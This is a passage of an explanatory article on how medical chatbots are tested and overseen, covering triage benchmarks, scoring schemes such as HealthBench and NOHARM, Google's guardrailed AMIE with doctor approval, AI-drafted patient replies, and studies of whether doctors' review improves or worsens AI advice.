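News reports widely repeated the 52% figure, but it comes from only 64 answers to four vignettes, which covered two diagnoses. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and it didn't underestimate any of them in 128 answers.

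The format of the test is a bigger problem. The prompt required the chatbot to answer with a letter, rely only on the message, and ask no clarifying questions, which are the first step in giving advice. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same vignettes through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the format but not the medical facts. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough changed a great deal with the format.

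| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original restrictions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

All the failures in the 50% row were recommendations to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. The scale has no letter for "today", so the language models that marked the answers put them under C, "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers were also conditional. For the patient who had symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to find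 out, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. The share that asked a question ranged from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the tendency not to ask isn't inherent to language models.

This critique has limits too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia. In an earlier version, they argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they dropped that claim when the fuller experiment contradicted it. The models also gave new answers in each format, so the researchers can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the markers scored it.

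The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss in practice. Some of the findings still hold. In every format, the newer models mostly chose care less urgent than the emergency department for the asthma case that described only symptoms, although the physician who checked a sample of the answers thought this was reasonable. The format is also unlikely to explain the crisis banner's behaviour, because the researchers used the same template with and without the blood results.

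Conditional advice is also less safe than it looks, because a nauseous, thirsty person has to find a meter, read two numbers, compare them with a threshold and act on the result. The Oxford volunteers failed to use about half of the correct suggestions they received, even though they were sitting comfortably at a computer.

OpenAI has since changed the models. By July 2026, the health feature ran on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay*. OpenAI's figure of more than 99% for recommending emergency care is for these later models, so it doesn't contradict the January test.

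### How to score advice

Medical advice is harder to grade than a multiple-choice exam because it can be partly right in many ways. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote a separate set of grading criteria for each conversation. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) describes a total of 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, or roughly ten criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. A language model decides which criteria the chatbot's reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

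Here is an invented marking scheme for three possible replies to the headache patient's message. Reply 1 resembles the one the volunteer received. Reply 2 mentions a possible bleed and asks how quickly the pain came on. Reply 3 also mentions a possible bleed and tells the patient to go straight to hospital.

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to go to an emergency department now | +10 | | | +10 |
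| Asks how quickly the headache came on | +8 | | +8 | |
| Mentions a bleed as a possible cause | +5 | | +5 | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Recommends rest at home with no warning signs to watch for | −6 | −6 | | |
| Total, out of a possible 25 | | −4 | 15 | 17 |
| Score | | −16% | 60% | 68% |

HealthBench's method correctly rates Reply 1 as terrible, which an exam on headaches would not have done. It also rewards asking a question, so it covers more of the six steps than a diagnosis test does. But Replies 2 and 3 get similar scores, even though they could lead to very different outcomes that night. Reply 2 is fine if the patient answers, but dangerous if the patient panics at the word "bleed" and closes the laptop, or decides to wait and see. Because HealthBench marks only one reply, it can't measure whether anyone understood the advice or followed it.

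A single percentage also mixes serious omissions with trivial ones. A reply could lose ten points for not advising the user to go to the hospital, then make up most of those points with thorough, well-phrased information about migraine. The physicians' weights reduce this problem but don't remove it.

NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures the potential harm in models' medical advice. Its 100 cases come from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. For each case, experts rated possible actions, over 4,000 in all, by how appropriate they were and how much harm they could do. A model can cause harm by recommending a dangerous action or by omitting a necessary one. Of the 31 models tested, the worst gave advice with the potential for severe harm in about 22% of cases. Omissions made up about 77% of the harmful errors.

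By this count, the headache reply is an error of omission. Wu and colleagues also found that a model's safety score was only moderately correlated (about 0.6) with its scores on tests of knowledge and general ability, so test scores don't reliably identify the safest model. The best models still scored higher on safety than the generalist doctors in the comparison.

NOHARM tests the middle steps of giving advice. Its cases reach the model as a doctor's written question, so the doctor has already drawn out the facts and will explain the answer to the patient. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) covers more steps, separately scoring a triage tool's follow-up questions, diagnosis, recommendation to the patient and summary for the clinician, which would at least show which step failed. However, GPT-5.2 simulates its patients, and the Oxford results give good reason to doubt that simulated patients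 behave like real ones.

Communication may be the hardest part to score. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters judged communication skills in twelve of the Oxford conversations. When one chatbot failed to respond, one rater attributed this to a technical fault and the other called it "hostile".

### Which steps need a doctor?

Better design could fix much of the first step. A developer can require a chatbot to ask how quickly a severe headache came on before it says anything else about it, much as a telephone triage nurse follows a script. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that US users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so patients no longer have to remember every drug and diagnosis. But those records won't show how quickly a new headache came on, so the chatbot still has to ask.

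Chatbots built to take a medical history can do so with real patients. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess tested one, AMIE, on 98 people who had booked urgent primary care appointments in Boston. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the clinicians who watched the conversations never had to stop one for safety. They flagged one fabricated statement and stepped in to clarify something in five cases. These patients were already going to see a doctor, so a mistake about urgency would have mattered less than it would for someone using a chatbot at home.

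Instructions can also improve the choice of disposition. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant then got 90% of the vignettes right, the best result in their study. A chatbot could also improve how it words its advice by putting the one necessary action at the top, leaving out the third and fourth possible diagnoses, and asking the patient to say what they plan to do.

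A doctor can add more when the missing information isn't in words. The doctor can examine the patient, and one who has known the patient for years may realise that this person never complains, so the word "terrible" should be taken seriously. A doctor can also discuss what the patient wants when the medically best option is one the patient dreads. A doctor or nurse can order a scan, call an ambulance and phone the next morning to find out whether the patient went, although a clinic could automate the reminder to make that call.

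A doctor who only reads and approves drafts works mainly on the middle steps, where the models are already strongest. The doctor also approves the advice before the patient reads it, so approval can't catch the mistake seen in the Oxford conversations, when a volunteer had the right answer on the screen but chose something else. Somebody has to speak to the patient afterwards to catch that.

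## How can a doctor check advice before the patient sees it?

A doctor can check a chatbot's advice first only if the chatbot withholds it until the doctor approves it. This is difficult because companies train chatbots to be helpful, and a worried patient will ask directly what is wrong. Google designed guardrailed AMIE, a version of its history-taking chatbot AMIE, for asynchronous oversight, in which a doctor reviews the advice after the conversation. The chatbot interviews the patient without giving an opinion. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and reports a trial in which actors played the patients.

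### From the first question to the approved message

The system consists of several agents, which are copies of one language model with different instructions. The model is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old.

The interviewing agent works in three phases. It first takes a general history, covering the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each question, it updates a summary of the patient to help identify what is still missing. Once it has enough information for a provisional differential diagnosis, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks narrower questions that could help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. If the headache patient hasn't yet mentioned how fast the pain came on, the agent can ask at this stage. Finally, it presents its summary, asks the patient to correct it, takes any last questions and explains that a doctor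 will receive the transcript.

A guardrail agent checks every message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation about treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle. If the agent finds any, it makes up to three attempts to rewrite the message. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

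The boundary is blurry, though. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations agreed with one another only 80% of the time. Read literally, the rule also forbids AMIE to tell the headache patient to go to an emergency department, since that is a recommendation tailored to one person. A clinic that adopted the design would need an exception for emergencies.

After the conversation, another agent writes a SOAP note, a format that doctors use to hand over patients. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the possible diagnoses, with reasons) and plan. The agent writes the facts before the assessment so that the diagnosis is based on an organised history. It then turns the whole note into a plain-language message for the patient.

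The template for the history includes fields for the symptom's onset, location, duration and severity, and the agent has to enter "N/A" if the conversation doesn't include the information. This could matter a great deal for the headache patient, because a doctor in a hurry is more likely to notice "N/A" next to "onset" than a question missing from a long transcript.

The doctor sees all of this on one screen, which Google designed with ten outpatient physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks the patient to come for a follow-up consultation.

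### The trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues compared AMIE with the people whom doctors normally supervise. They recruited 20 primary care doctors with about five years' experience or less, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a doctor's supervision. Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. AMIE and the clinicians all worked by text, followed the same rule against giving advice, and produced a SOAP note and a draft message.

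Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. A separate group of 19 doctors graded the notes and messages before and after the review.

| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Covered the scenario's warning signs | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
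| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Graders rated the reviewed case favourably overall | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The early-career doctors had the most trouble withholding advice, probably because they normally tell patients what they think. Before any reviewer had seen the case, one told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because it was important to adjust the drug dose. AMIE's lapses were milder, and the graders found no conversation in which it definitely gave advice. But only one grader judged each conversation on this point, so the difference between 90% and 91.7% is not meaningful.

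A language model measured diagnostic accuracy by comparing each note with the scenario's known answer. AMIE's full list of possible diagnoses included that answer in 91.7% of scenarios.

The comparison in the table is unfair to the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians normally talk to patients and examine them, but here they had to type and follow an unfamiliar rule, with no training in working that way. The study probably underestimates them. The researchers also warn that actors can't fully stand in for patients and that the 60 scenarios don't represent ordinary practice. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. The study is better evidence that the process can run from start to finish than that AMIE takes a better history than a nurse practitioner.

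Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study, so this isn't a side-by-side comparison. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take 12, and a doctor could handle five patients an hour instead of three. That is useful, but it doesn't let one doctor supervise hundreds of conversations a day. Reviews of AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, most likely because AMIE wrote longer notes.

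### What the reviewers changed

Across all three groups, the reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit, most often in the plan. They shortened AMIE's notes, added missing tests and recommended more urgent care where a draft had not been urgent enough. They also reliably corrected false details in all three groups' notes. In one note, AMIE had missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Such errors were about as common in the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' notes, and somewhat more common in the early-career doctors'.

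Reviewers' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better. Across 60 scenarios, the edits improved the diagnosis in 4, worsened it in 13 and did neither in 43. When reviewers edited the other groups' notes, they improved 12 of the early-career doctors' diagnoses and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'.

The reviewers can't be faulted for the 43 unchanged cases, because AMIE's top diagnosis was usually right already. It is more worrying that 13 cases got worse after review and only 4 got better. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could partly be regression to the mean, since notes that start with high scores have more room to fall. The reviewers also had no training in the task, and they and the graders may have pictured different clinics with different tests available. Some edits had purposes that a score for diagnostic quality doesn't measure, such as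 shortening the note by removing AMIE's justification of its diagnosis.

The review improved recommendations about follow-up but tended to worsen the choice of tests, which AMIE was good at. Graders thought that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. All three groups also made the mistake of not recommending more urgent care more often than the mistake of recommending it needlessly, and the first mistake is more dangerous for a patient who may have a brain bleed.

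In interviews, seven of the reviewers raised a problem that seems easier to fix. They found editing tiring, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once. They also wanted more options than sending the message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, scheduling a blood test or calling an ambulance. For example, if a patient's note doesn't say when their headache began, neither existing option is right, and the doctor should phone the patient.

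### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) relied on a different safeguard when AMIE interviewed real patients in Boston. The study ran between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess. One hundred patients with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them attended their appointments. At the end of the chat, AMIE told patients what might be wrong, as something to discuss with their doctor, without anyone approving its messages first.

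A physician watched the patient's screen over a video call, with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians shared this work. They had instructions to stop the chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI badly upset the patient, if the conversation itself could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

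As TechTarget reported, no supervisor had to stop a conversation. The paper reports three occasions, not six, on which a supervisor commented to the patient on the content. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and there was none. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as still to come. Two of the three comments concerned urgency, which chatbots also had difficulty judging in the triage tests.

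A hundred conversations without a stop is encouraging, but it's statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health. These checks should have kept out the headache patient. But excluding patients depends on accurate booking information, and two people turned out during the chat to belong to an excluded group because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their booking.

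Evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors and other clinicians, without knowing the source of each. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were. The clinic's doctors did better on practicality and cost. They had the medical record, could examine the patient and knew the clinic, so they could order fewer tests and choose ones the patient could get. AMIE had only the chat, so it reasonably kept more possibilities open.

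The doctors also had AMIE's transcript and summary, so their opinions weren't independent of AMIE's. Among those who had read the material and filled in a survey, 57% thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. But in 16 of the 60 returned surveys, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read it. Research staff had to email the transcripts because the chatbot wasn't connected to the clinic's records, and a review step can fail if the document arrives late.

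Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without a control group, the results can't show whether AMIE improves care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* mentions a larger, nationwide randomised study with the US healthcare provider Included Health that may help answer this, but it was still under way at the time.

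### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Some doctors already use a simpler version of approval before release, in which software drafts their replies to patients. Patients send messages through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record.

UC San Diego Health was among the first to build automated drafting of replies into its records system, in 2023. A language model drafts a reply to the incoming message, typically in under a minute. The doctor sees the draft next to the message and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". By default, the reply ends with a line saying that software generated part of it and that the named doctor reviewed and edited it.

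*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) prints some drafts beside the replies doctors sent. One patient wrote that their knee pain had gone away but their elbow still hurt. The draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physiotherapy. The doctor kept the opening sentence about the knee, deleted the rest, and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a fall or a blow, so an examination should come first. Another patient was losing weight on a drug and had found a pharmacy that stocked a particular dose. The draft offered a new prescription at that dose and suggested an appointment to discuss it. The doctor kept the pleasantries, removed the offer, and asked how the patient felt about a fairly high dose with a risk of side effects.

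Doctors can review AI-drafted replies before sending them to patients, but this takes time. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased the time doctors spent reading by 21.8%. The time they spent writing didn't change significantly, and their replies became 17.9% longer.

Other hospitals have had similar experiences. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that Stanford staff felt less burdened and less exhausted even though they saved no time. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied 75 professionals at a New York health system, where the software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covers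 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties, and *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers a Dutch-language hospital.

| | Share of drafts used | Effect on staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| New York | 19% | About 7% faster per reply |
| 13 specialties | 38% | 23 seconds saved by support staff, 3 by clinicians |
| Dutch-language hospital | 58% | Faster writing, cancelled out by longer reading |

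NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the New York saving at 24 seconds, a median of 331 against 355, but staff often lost it by reading drafts they didn't use. A clinician who saves three seconds on each of 50 messages a day saves two and a half minutes. Most of these figures date from 2023 and 2024, when much weaker models wrote the drafts. Better drafts should need less editing, but a doctor still has to read them, and reading took up the extra time.

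In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth compared AI drafts of replies to patients with the replies clinicians had written to the same messages, and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete. With a plain prompt, three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers produced drafts that contained about a quarter of the content in the clinicians' replies. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything the clinicians had written. The drafts covered the right kinds of topic much more often, so they tended to be relevant without matching what the clinician wanted to tell the patient. Clinicians also differ, so a draft that one deletes might suit another.

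The models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. This is the headache problem again, except that here a doctor can catch it. But a doctor who starts from a fluent draft with no questions has to think of the missing question on their own.

When doctors at the Dutch-language hospital kept more than a tenth of a draft, they used about 86% of it in the reply they sent. The drafts may have been good, or the doctors may not have read them carefully. Researchers can't tell which from editing figures, so they have had to plant errors in drafts to find out.

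### Cost, delay and what the reviewer can see

Doctors also supervise decisions in a lighter way, by co-signing them. A nurse practitioner or junior doctor sees the patient and decides what to do, and in some places a senior doctor must sign the prescription, test order or referral. Guardrailed AMIE extends this requirement to everything the patient hears about diagnosis and treatment.

| | Live supervision | Approval before release | Co-signature |
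|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's time | The whole conversation, plus a talk with the patient afterwards | About 60% of a text consultation for AMIE, or a minute or two for a portal message | Usually short: an order and the note behind it |
| Patient's wait | None during the chat, but a doctor must be free when it starts | Until the doctor gets to the case | Only for the item that needs a signature |
| What the doctor sees | The conversation as it happens, with a chance to speak to the patient | The transcript or message, and the draft | Usually a colleague's conclusions |

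Live supervision gives the reviewer the most information, but it defeats the purpose of having a chatbot, because a doctor who watches an entire interview could have conducted it instead. It makes sense for a system's first hundred patients, when nobody knows how it behaves with real people, but is hard to justify after thousands. It is also less convenient for patients. The Boston study required them to have a laptop or desktop computer for screen-sharing, and supervisors had to help some of them set it up.

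Co-signing takes a senior doctor little time because they can rely on a licensed colleague who has met the patient and usually examined them. A chatbot's referral involves no such colleague, so a doctor who signs one after glancing at the summary trusts it as much as a colleague's judgment, with much less reason to. To approve a chatbot's referral, the doctor needs at least the transcript and a way to reach the patient.

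The French company Alan uses an arrangement between live supervision and later approval. Its chatbot, Mo, answers patients directly, and a GP must rate each of its messages within 15 minutes, according to *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024). The GP can hide a message or take over the conversation, after which Mo doesn't resume. At the end, the GP reads the whole conversation and must check in with the patient. One GP can presumably supervise several conversations at once this way, and the check-in gives the patient a chance to mention anything the chat missed. However, a bad answer can stay on the patient's screen for up to 15 minutes. This risk is easier to accept because Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo.

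Doctors could instead review only the cases in which the chatbot's confidence is low, which would take less of their time. In India, a chatbot called ASHABot does something like this for community health workers, passing questions it can't answer to a group of nurse-midwives. But this works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In the Boston clinic it wasn't, because AMIE's confidence rose as its conversations went on, whether or not it had the right diagnosis. A fixed escalation rule, like the one for severe headaches with a stiff neck, avoids this problem because it depends on the patient's symptoms rather than the chatbot's confidence.

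## Does a doctor's review make the advice better?

Making patients wait for a doctor's approval is worthwhile only if doctors' changes do more good than harm. When doctors edited guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses, they made 13 worse and four better. Whether other reviewers would also do more harm than good depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how they change its right and wrong answers.

### The arithmetic of review

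Suppose the chatbot errs in a share e of cases. The doctor fixes a share s of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the correct answers by changing them into worse ones. The wrong answers that remain are the errors the doctor missed, e(1 − s), plus the false overrides, (1 − e)f:

final error rate = e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if the doctor corrects more wrong answers than they make right answers wrong. If e is the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong, s is the share of those the doctor corrects, and f is the share of right answers the doctor makes wrong, then es must be larger than (1 − e)f. Review therefore helps only when e is larger than f/(s + f).

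If a doctor corrects 40% of a chatbot's wrong answers and changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the review reduces errors only when the chatbot's error rate is above a threshold of 0.05/0.45, or 11.1%. Here is how that doctor's review affects 1,000 answers from chatbots of different quality.

| Chatbot's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
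| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 (16%) |
| 11.1% | 111 | 44 | 44 | 111 (11.1%) |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 48 | 78 (7.8%) |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 (6.1%) |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row. But the best chatbot leaves only 20 errors to fix and 980 correct answers that the doctor could wrongly change, so the same kind of review that lowers the error rate in the first row triples it in the last.

Both s and f would change as chatbots improved. The remaining errors would probably be harder to spot, which would lower s. Doctors who had learned to trust the chatbot would change fewer answers, right or wrong, which would lower both. A doctor who approves everything has an s and an f of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. This is the extreme case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It wastes the doctor's time and gives patients false reassurance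 but, unlike false overrides, doesn't make the advice worse. Reducing automation bias can increase false overrides, so a clinic that tells its reviewers to be more sceptical may catch more errors but also spoil more good answers.

The formula also gives a missed brain bleed the same weight as a needless blood test. In the 2% row, the doctor corrects eight answers and introduces errors into 49, so review is still worth having if the average error it fixes would have done more than about six times as much harm as the average error it introduces. That could easily be true. Patients would clearly be better off if two of the eight corrected answers had mistaken a brain bleed for migraine and most of the 49 new errors were unnecessary appointments. But a doctor can also change "go to hospital now" to "see your GP on Monday", so we can't assume that the errors review fixes are more serious than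 the ones it introduces.

### Doctors with a chatbot against the chatbot alone

BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone, and notes that recent results contradict it.

The best-known of these results is now history, since it concerns GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 26 senior doctors and 24 trainees an hour to work through up to six vignettes. They randomly assigned the doctors to use their normal references, or those references plus GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning,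 gives the median scores:

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual references | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could easily be due to chance, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 also didn't save a significant amount of time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors averaged 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without.

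Doctors using the tool scored 76%, although it scored 92% on its own. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. Poor prompting is the most hopeful one, because training or better design could fix it.

Later trials have found more benefit from giving doctors a chatbot, but haven't shown that doctors with one do better than the chatbot alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five vignettes, and those with GPT-4 scored more than six points higher than those without. *AI Consilium* (2026), which surveys this research, adds that the doctors with GPT-4 took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 on its own.

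A more recent trial, reported in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), used a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The 101 US generalists who took part each wrote management plans for six cases from an expanded version of the NOHARM benchmark. The plans didn't affect any patient's care. Each doctor did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with whatever tools they liked. Doctors scored higher with AI help, but they still did worse than many AI systems working alone.

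Doctors who used the chatbot exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left out valuable actions it had recommended, which has the same effect as a false override. They also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed, but they gained less from these than they lost by leaving out good advice. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added the chatbot's good suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' own and the chatbot's.

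OpenAI's HealthBench tested more directly whether doctors can improve a finished answer. Physicians received answers from OpenAI's models and tried to write better ones. They improved on answers from the September 2024 models, but on average could not improve on those from the April 2025 models. This is the closest thing to a test of the clinic's approval step, and it suggests that the step had stopped raising the average score by early 2025. However, under HealthBench's scoring, a doctor who shortens a long reply so that a frightened patient can absorb it will tend to lose points, even though the shorter reply may be better for that patient.

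### The same pattern outside medicine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing small online jobs. The researchers measured differences using Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

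People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23. The second figure hides a split that matters a lot for oversight:

| Who was better alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| The person | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

One team in the sample ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

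If this carries over to medicine, a doctor who reviews the work of a chatbot with better diagnostic reasoning is in the bottom row. It may not carry over, because most of the experiments predate modern chatbots and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed list of options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better, by 0.19, though this could be chance. Writing to a patient is arguably closer to these tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about better ways to divide it.

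### Measuring both rates at once

Most of these trials report only a score for the doctor and a score for the model, which isn't enough to work out s and f. One exception is a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own.

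Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. As a test of whether AI helps doctors, this is a clear success. As a test of whether doctors improve the AI's answers, it looks quite different. The published counts allow the 736 final answers to be sorted by whether CORA was right:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

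CORA was wrong 92 times, so e is 12.5%. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those cases, which makes s 34%. They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, so f is 10%. At those rates, review helps only if the AI errs more than about 24% of the time, and CORA erred half as often. The doctors' final error rate was 17.4%, about five points higher than if they had copied CORA's answers.

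The doctors abandoned a correct answer that they shared with CORA only six times. In the other 61 cases where CORA was right and the final answer was wrong, the doctor started with a wrong answer, saw CORA's correct one, and still finished with a wrong one. That mistake is understandable, because a dermatologist with ten years' experience has good reason to trust their own judgement over a computer's. The doctors were right to do so in 31 other cases.

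These rates won't transfer exactly to a clinic. Doctors who have already committed to an answer may want to defend it, and so may override more of the AI's answers, both good and bad, than doctors who only read a draft. Each question also had a single correct option. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model, and when Chanda and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 on a larger set of questions, it erred only about 7% of the time. A lower error rate would make review look even worse, unless doctors also overrode the AI less often.

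Doctors were more likely to be swayed by CORA when they thought its citations supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% otherwise. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who already half believes an answer may judge its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, other research also gives little reason to think that explanations solve the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues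 in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in a chatbot's advice, because a good chatbot makes too few mistakes on its own. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for one such randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

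In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases. The second group's averages include the three vignettes where the advice was good. If both groups did equally well on these, the second group named the right disease in about 62% of the vignettes with faulty advice, nearly 30 points below the first group. So the doctors resisted bad advice more often than they gave in to it, but their training evidently didn't fully protect them from it.

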